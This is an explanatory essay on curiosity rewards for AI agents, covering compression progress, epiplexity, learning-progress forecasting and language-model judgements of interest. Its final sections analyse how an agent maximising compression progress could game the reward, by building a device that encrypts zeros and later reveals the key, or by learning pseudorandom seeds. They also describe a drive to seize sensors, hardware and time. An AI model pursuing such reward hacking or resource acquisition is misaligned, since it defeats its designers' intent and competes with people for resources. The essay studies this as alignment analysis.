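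Computational depth doesn't match compression progress perfectly, because it depends on which programs exist, while compression progress depends on which programs the learner finds. A million bits from one of the secret-key generators described earlier look like noise to an agent without the key. Their computational depth is close to zero, because a short program containing the generator and the key can print them almost immediately. If someone revealed the key, the agent could compress the data by nearly a million bits, a saving that computational depth doesn't include.

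Bennett separately calls objects "cryptic" when their nearly minimal programs are hard to find from the objects themselves. An agent deciding what to study would need to know about this difficulty as well as depth. It also can't calculate K(x), so it never knows for certain how many more bits it could cut from its description. It can only watch the description get shorter, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber use complexity-runtime profiles to ask whether past savings predict future ones.

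## Can an agent tell what is worth learning before it learns it?

Compression progress and information gain measure learning after it has happened. An agent choosing among ten thousand books needs to estimate how much it would learn from each one before reading it. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, when they trained a language model on games such as Wordle and Battleship. Playing the games took more computing than learning from them. They write that, without further assumptions, an agent can find out whether it would learn anything from a game only by playing it.

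Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why it is hard for an agent to learn which things will teach it something. A book that taught the agent a lot yesterday teaches it little today, and when the agent trains on many items at once, it can't easily tell which of them caused an improvement. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a forecast of progress must account for the learning algorithm, its settings and the learner's current state, as well as the item. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask how much an agent can infer from its past progress alone.

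### The complexity-runtime profile

The complexity-runtime profile of a string x plots the length of its shortest program against the running time allowed. The curve never rises. For the million-digit string in the previous section, it starts at 1,000,000 bits, drops to 400,000 at ten million steps and to 1,000 at a billion. Each drop is a discovery that takes that many steps of computing to make. An agent that had spent a hundred million steps would have seen one drop and have to decide whether to wait for another.

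In this theory, x is the new object joined to the agent's compressed record of everything it has seen. A new object may be pure noise or contain patterns of its own. It may also help compress the old record, as a Greek dictionary would if the agent had stored a Greek novel without understanding it.

Running times differ from machine to machine, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove their results with a related curve, which shows the length of the shortest total description for each model size. For the bent coin's record in the previous section, the total drops from 1,000,030 bits to about 469,040 once the model reaches about 40 bits and can include the coin's bias. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the rest of the description by about one bit, so the total stays nearly constant.

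The stagnation length is how many bits the model has grown since the last drop. On the coin's record, the last drop came at 40 bits, so if the agent has tried models of up to 140 bits, the stagnation length is 100 bits.

### The longer the wait, the smaller the chance

The main result is that

chance of a further drop ≈ 2^−(stagnation length)

After ten bits of stagnation, the chance is about one in a thousand, and after twenty bits it is about one in a million. However, the formula holds only up to a factor that can grow like a power of the string's length. For a million-bit string, that factor could easily be a million, which would make the ten-bit figure meaningless. After 100 bits of stagnation, the chance would still be below 1 in 10²⁴ even with that factor.

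The proof works by counting strings. If the best model of a string takes m bits and the whole description takes k, the other k − m bits describe random details, so about 2^(k−m) strings have the same curve. For the coin's record, about 2^469,000 strings do. A string with another drop beyond 140 bits needs a larger model, which leaves fewer bits for random details. Only about 2^468,900 strings have such a curve, or roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰ of those that look the same so far.

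The number and size of earlier drops hardly affect this forecast. If another drop comes, it will probably come just beyond the point the agent has reached. Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that, other things being equal, an agent should work on whatever most recently gave it a discovery. It will sometimes give up too early, because strings exist with nearly every possible curve, including a long flat stretch followed by a huge drop, though such strings are rare.

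### Three assumptions about the world

How rare they are depends on the prior, the weight each string has before the agent sees anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors.

- Under the length prior, a string's weight depends only on its length, as if a monkey had typed it at random.
- Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and a computer runs it, so strings with short programs get more weight.
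- The speed prior also reduces the weight of strings whose programs run for a long time.

Suppose the best description found so far takes 1,000 bits, the description length last dropped at a model size of 100 bits, and the agent has now reached a model size of 150 bits.

| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 850 times higher | 425 bits |
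| Speed | Practically zero | About 425 bits |

Together, the higher chance and the larger saving make the expected progress about 180,000 times greater under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. The expected progress is still a tiny number of bits, because a drop is so unlikely. The comparison is also rough, because the theory can only detect drops larger than about the logarithm of the string's length, and 2 bits is well below that. It also assumes that the unknown factors are the same under both priors and cancel out.

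Nobody knows which prior fits the world an agent would live in. In *Position*, the January version of the same paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn that the value of past progress as a guide is "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects". The later version suggests that weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set may keep yielding discoveries at every scale. For such objects, a long history of progress should predict further progress better than the date of the last discovery does, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber have no prior that captures this.

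### Running 2.4 billion small programs

Real computers can't reach most of the running times in the theory. Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert model sizes into running times with the fast-growing busy beaver function, and on that scale, as with sophistication, a million steps and a quadrillion steps are nearly the same. The theorem therefore doesn't directly help an agent decide whether to spend another hour on a problem.

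To see whether the pattern also holds for realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain size on three simple systems, for at most 100,000 steps each. A 2-tag system repeatedly removes two letters from the front of a word and adds letters to the end, depending on the first letter removed. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven.

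| System | Programs | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag | Sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13, starting from "aaa" | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Starting patterns of up to 25 cells on a ring of 512 | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Up to 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs produced the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could draw that output's complexity-runtime profile. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the profile's last drop grew, and it was largest under the algorithmic prior. They report that the speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

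These experiments support the pattern, but they are a poor test of noise. Every 512-cell output of Rule 110 came from a starting pattern of at most 25 cells, so none of them was incompressible. The researchers also had exact profiles because they had run every program, whereas a learner sees only the descriptions it happens to find.

### What compressors and loss curves can measure

Running a file compressor gives one point on the curve, the compressed length at that running time. Slower settings add more points. But a flat curve doesn't show that the data are random, because a compressor can miss a pattern, as it does with the digits of π.

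A neural network's current prediction loss isn't enough to show what is worth learning either. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) point out that the loss can be low because a text is trivial, or high because it contains random details that don't matter. They had more success measuring how well a network predicts its own later internal states.

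The way the loss changes during training reveals more, and Finzi and colleagues use it to estimate a measure they call epiplexity. The definition resembles effective complexity, but it sets a limit on computing time and applies to a source of data instead of a single string. Among all programs P that run within the time limit, take the one that minimises

length of P + average bits needed to encode the data using P

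The length of this program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the randomness that remains for a learner with that much time.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per symbol and training lasts for 1,000 symbols. On random noise the loss stays at 3, so the area is zero. On a simple repeating pattern the loss might fall to zero within ten symbols, for an area of about 15 bits. On a text where the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 1, the area is 1,000 bits.

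One experiment measured the epiplexity of three cellular automata, each with an equally short rule. A network was given a row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. It learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30, so both had low epiplexity. On rule 54 it kept improving slowly, so epiplexity was high. Effective complexity, which sets no limit on computing time, would be low for all three.

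The area under the curve is a rough estimate. It is the difference between two description lengths, each of which may be an overestimate, so it can be too high or too low. A stricter method, in which one network learns from data generated by another, takes two to ten times as long. It usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank data in a similar order.

Epiplexity can also fall when the learner gets more computing power. On the cellular automaton rule 54, it rose at first as the network learned more shortcuts. Beyond a certain compute budget, a network that simulated the automaton step by step did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly.

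For an agent choosing what to study, the main problem is that it has to finish training before it has the curve. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a cheap signal for each batch of training data. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to get around this by extending the curve into the future. During training, their program fits a formula to the loss on each kind of text:

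loss after n tokens = ε + β × n^−α

Here ε is the level at which the loss should eventually settle. If we ignore the effect of one kind of text on another, which the full method includes, the predicted gain in epiplexity from the next token is

α × (current loss − ε)

With a loss of 3, a floor of 2 and α = 0.3, the predicted gain is 0.3. For static, the loss is already at the floor, so the predicted gain is zero. It would also be zero for a text on which the network's loss had levelled off just before a sudden drop, because the formula would wrongly use that plateau as the floor.

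Su and colleagues used the forecasts to choose training data for language models and got a small gain. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. With 124 million parameters, their model practically tied with the earlier method, at 39.5% to 39.4%.

### An agent that predicts its own progress

An agent can also make forecasts about things it has never tried if they resemble things it has tried. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It reports that tasks with similar representations inside a language model also have similar learning curves. The paper predicted the learning curve of a held-out task from that task's similarity to other tasks and those tasks' curves, with an R² between 0.67 and 0.84 (1 would be perfect).

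Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent that works this way. The agent is a language model with 248 million parameters that acts in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up and grow plants and animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% are impossible because the scene lacks something they require. Only 0.1%, about 25, involve growing a carnivore, which takes the most steps.

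1. A separately trained copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of achieving it.
2. The program keeps training this predictor on the results of the agent's latest attempts.
3. It also stores older versions of the predictor. The estimated progress on a goal is the difference between the current and the older prediction, ignoring the sign. If the chance has risen from 20% to 35%, the estimate is 0.15.
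4. The agent picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, apart from a share of random picks that falls from 100% to 20%.

The predictor places similar goals close together, so learning to grow one plant also changes the estimates for other plants. In eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, this was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. A method with hand-made groups learned faster, but the researchers had put all the impossible goals in a separate group.

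On goals it had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted chance of success was off by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.53 for a method that tracked every goal separately and 0.09 for the method that used hand-made groups of goals. MAGELLAN's error was largest on goals involving carnivores, at 0.30.

MAGELLAN estimates past progress, on the assumption that it will continue. When no goal shows any progress, the agent has to find a promising one by chance, and only one random pick in a thousand is a carnivore goal. Random picks also waste attempts. Even at their final rate of 20%, they send the agent to an impossible goal in 16% of its attempts.

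Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so an impossible goal always fails and its estimate can settle at zero. A goal such as "guess the next coin flip" would be harder to dismiss because MAGELLAN counts both rises and falls in success as progress. Lucky and unlucky streaks would keep the agent somewhat interested, like the static in the earlier example.

Tajwar and colleagues' estimate has a worse problem with chance. They divide the standard deviation of the agent's scores on a game by the average score, and favour groups of games where this ratio is high. For a game that the agent wins with probability p, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p). It falls as the agent gets better at a game of skill, but for a lottery that the agent wins once in a hundred tries, it stays at about 10 however much the agent plays. Their games reward skill, so the problem didn't come up.

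*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether large language models can forecast the progress of AI research agents. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the first fifth of every run on 100 tasks and had them rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Their rank correlations were 0.72 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best statistical method reached 0.54, though the margins of error overlap. The models only matched a simple statistical method at forecasting final scores, and they predicted gains that did not occur during long stretches without improvement.

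### Encrypted data look like noise

Better forecasting can't solve every case. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of the secret-key generators described earlier, like coin flips, has almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time. The exact complexity-runtime profile distinguishes the two, because it drops almost at once for the generator's output and never for coin flips. But a learner without a 256-bit key would have to search through up to 2²⁵⁶ keys to find the drop.

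The same limit applies to every practical estimate, whether it comes from a compressor, a loss curve or a trained predictor. If a fast program regularly gave encrypted files a higher score for learning potential than coin flips, anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which a secure cipher prevents.

An estimate therefore has to treat coin flips and encrypted data alike. If it gives both a low score, the agent ignores the coin flips, as the noise test requires, but it also ignores the encrypted file. That is reasonable as long as the agent can't get the key, but if the key later turns up, the agent will have missed a saving of nearly a million bits. If the estimate gives both a high score to avoid missing that saving, the agent spends its time on coin flips. The agent can tell the two apart in advance only with evidence from outside the data, such as having seen someone encrypt the file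 or having encrypted it itself.

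## Do these measures keep an agent on useful matters?

An agent that could forecast its own learning perfectly might still spend all its time learning things nobody needs. These distractions have real, learnable structure, so compression progress and information gain fully reward the agent for studying them.

### The endless hotel

Suppose an agent works in a hotel with infinitely many rooms. Each room has either striped or dotted wallpaper, with equal odds, and the agent can inspect one room per step. The wallpaper never changes, so the agent gains 1 bit of lasting information about its world the first time it inspects a room. A second look at the same room yields nothing, so information gain passes the noise test here. But the agent can keep gaining 1 bit per step forever by inspecting new rooms.

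The basement has a boiler that keeps breaking down. Learning all about its faults would yield 50 bits. If the agent has 1,000 steps, the total bits it gains depend on how long the boiler takes to study.

| Plan | Bits from boiler | Bits from wallpaper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect wallpaper only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Study the boiler for 25 steps, then inspect wallpaper | 50 | 975 | 1,025 |
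| Study the boiler for 100 steps, then inspect wallpaper | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The agent gains from studying the boiler only if that takes fewer than 50 steps. Even then, it spends the rest of its time looking at wallpaper, because it learns nothing new from repairing the boiler.

Random stripes and dots wouldn't attract an agent rewarded for compression progress, since no compressor can shorten a random list of them. But the agent would have the same problem if the pattern in each room followed a new rule, and finding the rule shortened its record of the wall. The rules would have to keep differing in kind, because if every design repeated a small motif, the compressor would soon learn that regularity and progress would stop.

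A longer life helps a curious agent learn useful things only if it runs out of trivial ones, such as the wallpaper in a hotel's rooms. Viteri and colleagues call one policy better than another if its observations can be used to reproduce the other's, but not the reverse. They prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a nonzero initial probability, the better policy always has a higher total information gain, provided the agent doesn't discount later gains. In a hotel with a million rooms, an agent that sees every room and studies the boiler therefore has a higher total than one that sees only the rooms. However, the total is the same if the agent leaves the boiler until last. The criterion also doesn't rank an agent that knows only the boiler above one that knows only the wallpaper, because neither agent's observations can be used to reproduce the other's.

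### The curse of curiosity

The real world resembles the endless hotel. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) measure what an agent has to learn by the entropy of its environment, the average number of bits needed to identify that environment. If it is one of 1,024 known arcade games, the entropy is at most 10 bits. For a robot that might have to work anywhere, the number is enormous or even infinite. An agent that gathers all information indiscriminately may spend all its time on irrelevant facts, which Lu and colleagues call the curse of curiosity. They borrow a 1966 example from Howard, in which a person is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, so news of either event carries the same number of bits.

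Their remedy is to reward only information about a learning target, a quantity the designer chooses. A good target takes few bits to learn, and learning it lets the agent act almost as well as possible.

Suppose an agent has 1,024 bent coins, each with one of 1,024 equally likely biases, and earns a point whenever the coin it tosses lands heads. Learning every bias takes 10,240 bits. Learning which coin is best takes at most 10 bits, after which the agent can toss that coin forever. If its target is which coin is best, the agent has no reason to keep studying a coin that is clearly worse than another. In the hotel, if the target is how to repair the boiler, studying the wallpaper yields zero bits about the target.

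Lu and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

regret ≤ √(bits in the target × sum of information ratios) + regret of the target policy

The target policy is what the agent would do if it already knew the target. The information ratio at each step is the square of the reward the agent expects to give up compared with that policy, divided by the bits it gains about the target. If the ratios stayed the same, cutting the target from 10,240 bits to 10 would make the first term 32 times smaller, but a new target usually changes the ratios too. A target can also be too narrow. Learning which of two particular coins is better takes only 1 bit, but the second term would be large because the best coin is probably among the other 1,022.

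Lu and colleagues write that targets reflect "a designer's intent". The designer also writes the reward function that defines regret, and so decides what counts as a good target. The bits measure only how much the agent still has to learn about the target.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the extra reward that an ideal learner could expect to earn by using it. Facts learned from watching television have no value if they can't increase the agent's future reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search. This measure ignores the wallpaper too, but its definition of usefulness depends entirely on the task reward.

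### Adding curiosity without changing the goal

In the earlier example of a maze with a screen of static, the agent neglected its task when the weight β on the curiosity reward was too high. A hotel with endless wallpaper to inspect can likewise distract an agent that is rewarded for keeping the boiler running. If the hotel had only 300 rooms, the agent would inspect them all and then go down to the basement to tend the boiler. A curiosity reward can thus distort behaviour for a while even if it runs out, and can permanently change which behaviour is best if it never does.

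Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, the wallpapered corridor has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. The agent gets 4.95 points for entering the corridor, then loses 0.05 at every step it stays. Discounted back to the moment it entered, those losses add up to 4.95, so staying forever earns it nothing overall. If it leaves, it pays the rest at once. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some tasks.

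Curiosity depends on what the agent has already seen, so a potential based only on its current state can't represent it. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, and they prove that rewards based on such a potential never change the best overall strategy for learning. Without discounting, information gain is one of these rewards, with the agent's certainty about its world as the potential.

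Ordinary training is harder to protect, because it favors policies that score well in each episode, and a policy can do that by raising the potential before the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the advantage from raising the potential eventually becomes negligible if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. They tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward, and used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. The agent tried more levers with the bonus than without it, then settled on the rewarding one. An agent with a bonus for varied choices kept switching between the rewarding lever and others. The proof doesn't cover the number of wallpaper designs seen in the endless hotel, because that number has no upper limit.

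In another test, a car had to build up speed by climbing one slope before it could reach a goal on the other. A bonus for being far from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the bonus. Using the car's current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn. The car reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus when the potential was its greatest distance so far.

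Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. The method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) takes back all the curiosity reward at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what the agent learned doesn't lose its value when the episode ends. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested the end-of-episode method in Montezuma's Revenge, along with one that takes the reward back after a delay and one that shrinks it to zero during training. None did better than RND alone. Their own method, which changes the curiosity reward only where it would alter which action is best for the task, did outperform RND. But its guarantee assumes exact values for future rewards, which a trained network can only estimate.

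All of these methods protect a task reward that somebody has already written. Without one, all policies are tied, and a potential that preserves their ranking keeps them tied. The agent then has no reason to prefer something useful, such as the boiler, to something useless, such as the wallpaper.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

It is hard to write a target or a task reward for an agent that is supposed to keep learning new skills. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that rearranges silverware indefinitely because each arrangement is slightly new. The paper proposes asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, on the grounds that the model has learned from people's writing about what interests and bores them.

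1. The program estimates the agent's learning progress on each task from recent changes in its success rate.
2. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others are interesting.
3. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones show equal progress, an agent guided by progress alone spends 86% of its practice on the boring ones. With the filter, that share falls to about 0.6%.

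Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used GPT-4 in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 also invented the tasks. The next table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
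|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more of the Crafter tasks even when the boring ones were counted, probably because skills such as collecting wood also help with collecting five pieces of it. But the researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mostly repetitions like "collect N wood". The result therefore shows that GPT-3 could spot near-copies, which is much easier than judging what is worth learning. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew from random tasks that were often too hard, so OMNI's lead there isn't due only to its selection of interesting tasks.

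Later systems gave the language model more to do. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had it write the code for new simulated worlds and their rewards, then compare each new task with similar earlier ones and discard it if it was dull. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) used one model to invent tests for another and check whether the tests were new. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extended that paper's prompts to ask for tasks that might reveal surprising abilities or failures.

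Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared language models' judgements with people's by having 12 models and 63 people rate 18 maths problems. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

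The models did worse at reproducing the range of opinion. On the 100-point scale, the ratings of two groups of people differed by 9.5 points on average, while GPT-5's differed from people's by 21.2. Pooling several models reduced the difference to about 9. The reasoning models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty, so an agent that relied on such a model would in effect be choosing hard problems. The two ratings shared at least 90% of their variation, compared with an average of 47% for people.

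The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers about whether images were interesting largely matched people's, but almost all the answers from both were yes. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which language models ranked research ideas, sometimes barely better than chance, though today's models may do better.

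### Interesting to whom?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but doubt that it will generalise. They argue that people and machines learn differently and start with different knowledge, so what teaches a person may not teach a machine. Collecting six pieces of wood after five would bore a person, but might help a network that can't yet count. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn next, and may be unable to distinguish promising directions from dead ends in fields people haven't explored.

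This objection is strong if the goal is to learn as much as possible. For safety, however, the agent is meant to follow human judgement, so it still passes the relevance test if it misses some useful lessons by staying with matters people care about. OMNI also measures learning progress from the agent's own results, so it doesn't rely on the language model to estimate what the agent can learn. But if the language model wrongly labels a task uninteresting, the task's weight falls a thousandfold and the agent will hardly ever try it.

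The reply is limited because people find many useless or dangerous things interesting, including explosions and other people's secrets. A language model's answer is also only an estimate of what people would say. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with regular human feedback.

### Can relevance come from the data alone?

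Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and effective complexity score a string of bits without regard to what the bits describe. If each room in a hotel has striped wallpaper exactly when the patient with the same number recovered in a drug trial, the list of wallpaper designs and the list of trial results are the same string. The three measures therefore give both lists the same score, although only the trial results could help a doctor. Information gain is also the same for an agent that starts out equally ignorant about both.

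What compression progress rewards depends on what the agent has already recorded. If its record is full of medical data, the trial results may help to compress that record, while the wallpaper won't. This supports Schmidhuber's hope that better explanations of the past will help with later tasks. But if the agent has only seen hotel corridors, its record is full of wallpaper, and the same reward will favour more wallpaper.

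An agent can therefore use a complexity measure to track how much it has learned, but relevance has to be defined outside the measure, by a target, a task reward, human judgement or the choice of data. Someone has to set the weights in Looks's weighted version of compression progress, and someone has to choose the test data for an audit of an agent's learning.

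## What would an agent build to score as high as possible?

The agent in the hotel chose among things that were already there. A more capable agent can also make things to study. Schmidhuber wants it to, since he defines curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" new regular data. The optimisation test therefore has to cover everything the agent could build.

### A billion encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, objected from the audience that an AI with this goal would instead build a device that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and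 then reveals the key. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

Both accounts come from critics. Schmidhuber is more cautious in his paper, where he writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he treats curiosity as an aid to this.

Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the agent can't tell the stream from coin flips, so it needs a billion bits to store the stream. Once it has the key, it can instead store the instruction "encrypt a billion zeros with this key". That takes 256 bits for the key, about 30 for the number, and perhaps 10,000 for a program that runs the cipher.

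| Event | Bits needed by the old compressor | Bits needed by the new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encrypted stream arrives | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| The key arrives and the agent uses it | 1,000,000,256 | About 10,300 | About 999,990,000 |

The agent can then repeat this with a new key each time, and the reward doesn't shrink with practice. Because it has already stored the cipher program, each further round adds only about 300 bits to its compressed record and earns about a billion bits of reward. Even if the agent knows exactly how the device works and that the stream contains only zeros, it can't use this knowledge to compress the next stream until it has the key.

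The device passes the noise test, because a stream whose key never arrives earns no reward. Unlike the delusion box, it doesn't falsify observations, and the key gives a shorter description of what the agent's sensors recorded.

### Why unreadable data cost nothing

The scheme works because the reward compares the old and new compressors on the same record. When a billion unreadable bits arrive, the compressed record gets a billion bits longer under both compressors, so the difference between them is still zero. The agent loses no reward by taking in the stream, and later it earns a reward for every bit it removes from the compressed record.

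We can see the effect by adding up the rewards over the agent's whole life, starting from an empty record:

total reward = sum of the bits that each observation added on arrival − length of the final compressed record

To score highly, the agent needs observations that take many bits to store when they arrive but few at the end. Encrypted zeros are almost ideal. Ordinary scenes work poorly because a good compressor already predicts most of what the camera will see.

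If the compressor can always store new data uncompressed, no observation adds more than its own length to the compressed history, so the total reward can't exceed the number of bits the agent receives. The agent already earns more than 99.99% of that limit in its first round with the device, so no scientific discovery could earn it noticeably more with the same sensors.

After that, the agent can increase its reward only by receiving more bits. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second over a lifetime of 3 billion seconds. At that rate, a billion bits take just under three hours, and a lifetime's reward can't exceed about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. Doubling the number of cameras or the agent's lifespan would double the limit.

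This is why compression progress fails the optimisation test, even though encrypting zeros hurts nobody. MIRI describes how capable agents with very different goals generally have reason to acquire resources, get more computing power and avoid being shut off. An agent with the device would always want more sensors, more memory to hold each stream until its key arrives, and more time, so it would compete with people for hardware and electricity.

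The designer could remove the agent's gain from the device by subtracting the bits that each observation adds from its reward. The total reward would then be minus the length of the final record, and each round with the device would lower it by about 300 bits. But the agent would also lose reward for almost everything else it saw, so its best plan would be to sit in the dark.

A task reward doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent can earn 100 points from the task in the time it takes to run one round with the device. The task gives more reward than the device only if the weight β on the curiosity reward is below about one in ten million. At that weight, a real discovery that saves 1,000 bits earns about 0.0001 points, so the agent has almost no reason to be curious about anything else.

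### Rayhawk's pseudorandom numbers

Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, and Moshe Looks of Google published it the following year in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. In this version, the agent records 2n bits from a pseudorandom number generator, like the secret-key generators described earlier. The generator's key, called the seed, has n bits. The agent then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's short program. This saves about n bits, and the agent can make n as large as it likes.

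Rayhawk was arguing against Schmidhuber's claim that compression progress explains human curiosity, art and humour. Most people would find the seed trick very dull, so compression progress can't be all that interests them.

Looks then examines how the reward for learning the seed depends on the way the agent counts computing time.

1. If computing time is free, the agent doesn't need the seed. It can store the start of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that start. This takes on the order of n bits, as storing the seed does, so learning the seed gains nothing.
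2. If each doubling of the running time costs one bit, the search is expensive. Trying all 2ⁿ seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which costs n + log₂ n bits. Looks puts the total at about n + log n before the agent learns the seed and about n afterwards, so the reward is only about log n.
3. If the agent is too limited to search at all, it receives the full reward of about n bits.

The figure in the second case appears too low. The search program also has to store the start of the sequence, which must be about n bits long because a shorter one would fit many seeds. The total for the search, counting both program length and running time, is therefore about 2n + log₂ n bits, which is no better than storing the whole sequence. With the seed, the total is about n + log₂ n bits. So the agent gains about n bits, as in the third case, and counting running time gives no real protection against Rayhawk's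 version.

It gives more protection against Yudkowsky's example, where the stream is far longer than the key. The next table applies the three cases to the billion encrypted zeros, leaving out fixed program lengths and assuming that the cipher takes one step per bit.

| Computing time | Cost before the key | Cost after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | About 256 bits | About 256 bits | About 0 |
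| One bit per doubling | About 520 bits | About 290 bits | About 230 bits |
| Agent can't search | About 1,000,000,000 bits | About 256 bits | About 1,000,000,000 bits |

However, the small reward in the second row is only theoretical. The agent calculates its reward by running its compressor on the record, and no computer could try 2²⁵⁶ keys. A real agent is therefore in the third row even if its formula penalizes time. Looks points out that compression progress is meant for agents with these computational limits.

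Schmidhuber describes the combination of planner and compressor that would earn the most reward from this scheme. When he asks how to maximise curiosity reward, he assumes a compressor with ordinary computational limits and considers pairing it with an ideal planner based on AIXI. This planner would be very good at finding the encryption device, but the compressor still couldn't break the cipher.

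### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes to repair the reward by giving each kind of data a weight:

reward = sum over kinds of data of (weight × bits saved)

Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, and books and pictures of faces a higher one. He calls this weighting less elegant but perhaps more practical, and argues that it fits people better because they care about faces and relationships for reasons other than compression. He thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

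The repair requires someone to supply the weights, because compression progress doesn't determine what is worth learning. Choosing those weights is much the same as choosing a learning target or writing a task reward.

The weights can also be exploited. Looks doesn't explain how the agent would sort its data into kinds, and both obvious methods have problems. If the weight depends on what the data turn out to contain, the device can encrypt a million copies of a familiar face instead of zeros and collect the full weighted reward. If the weight depends on how the data look before decoding, the encrypted stream gets no weight, but neither does any scientific record that looks random because nobody has found its pattern yet.

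Arbital calls the general problem the nearest unblocked strategy. A penalty that rules out the best-scoring plan often makes a similar plan the new best. If the designer bans ciphers, the agent can use Rayhawk's generator. If the designer bans revealed secrets, the agent can tell the device to fix 216 of the key's 256 bits in advance and leave 40 unknown. It can then find the key itself by trying at most about a trillion possibilities. A sealed audit, which the next section examines, instead stops the agent from choosing the data used to measure its progress.

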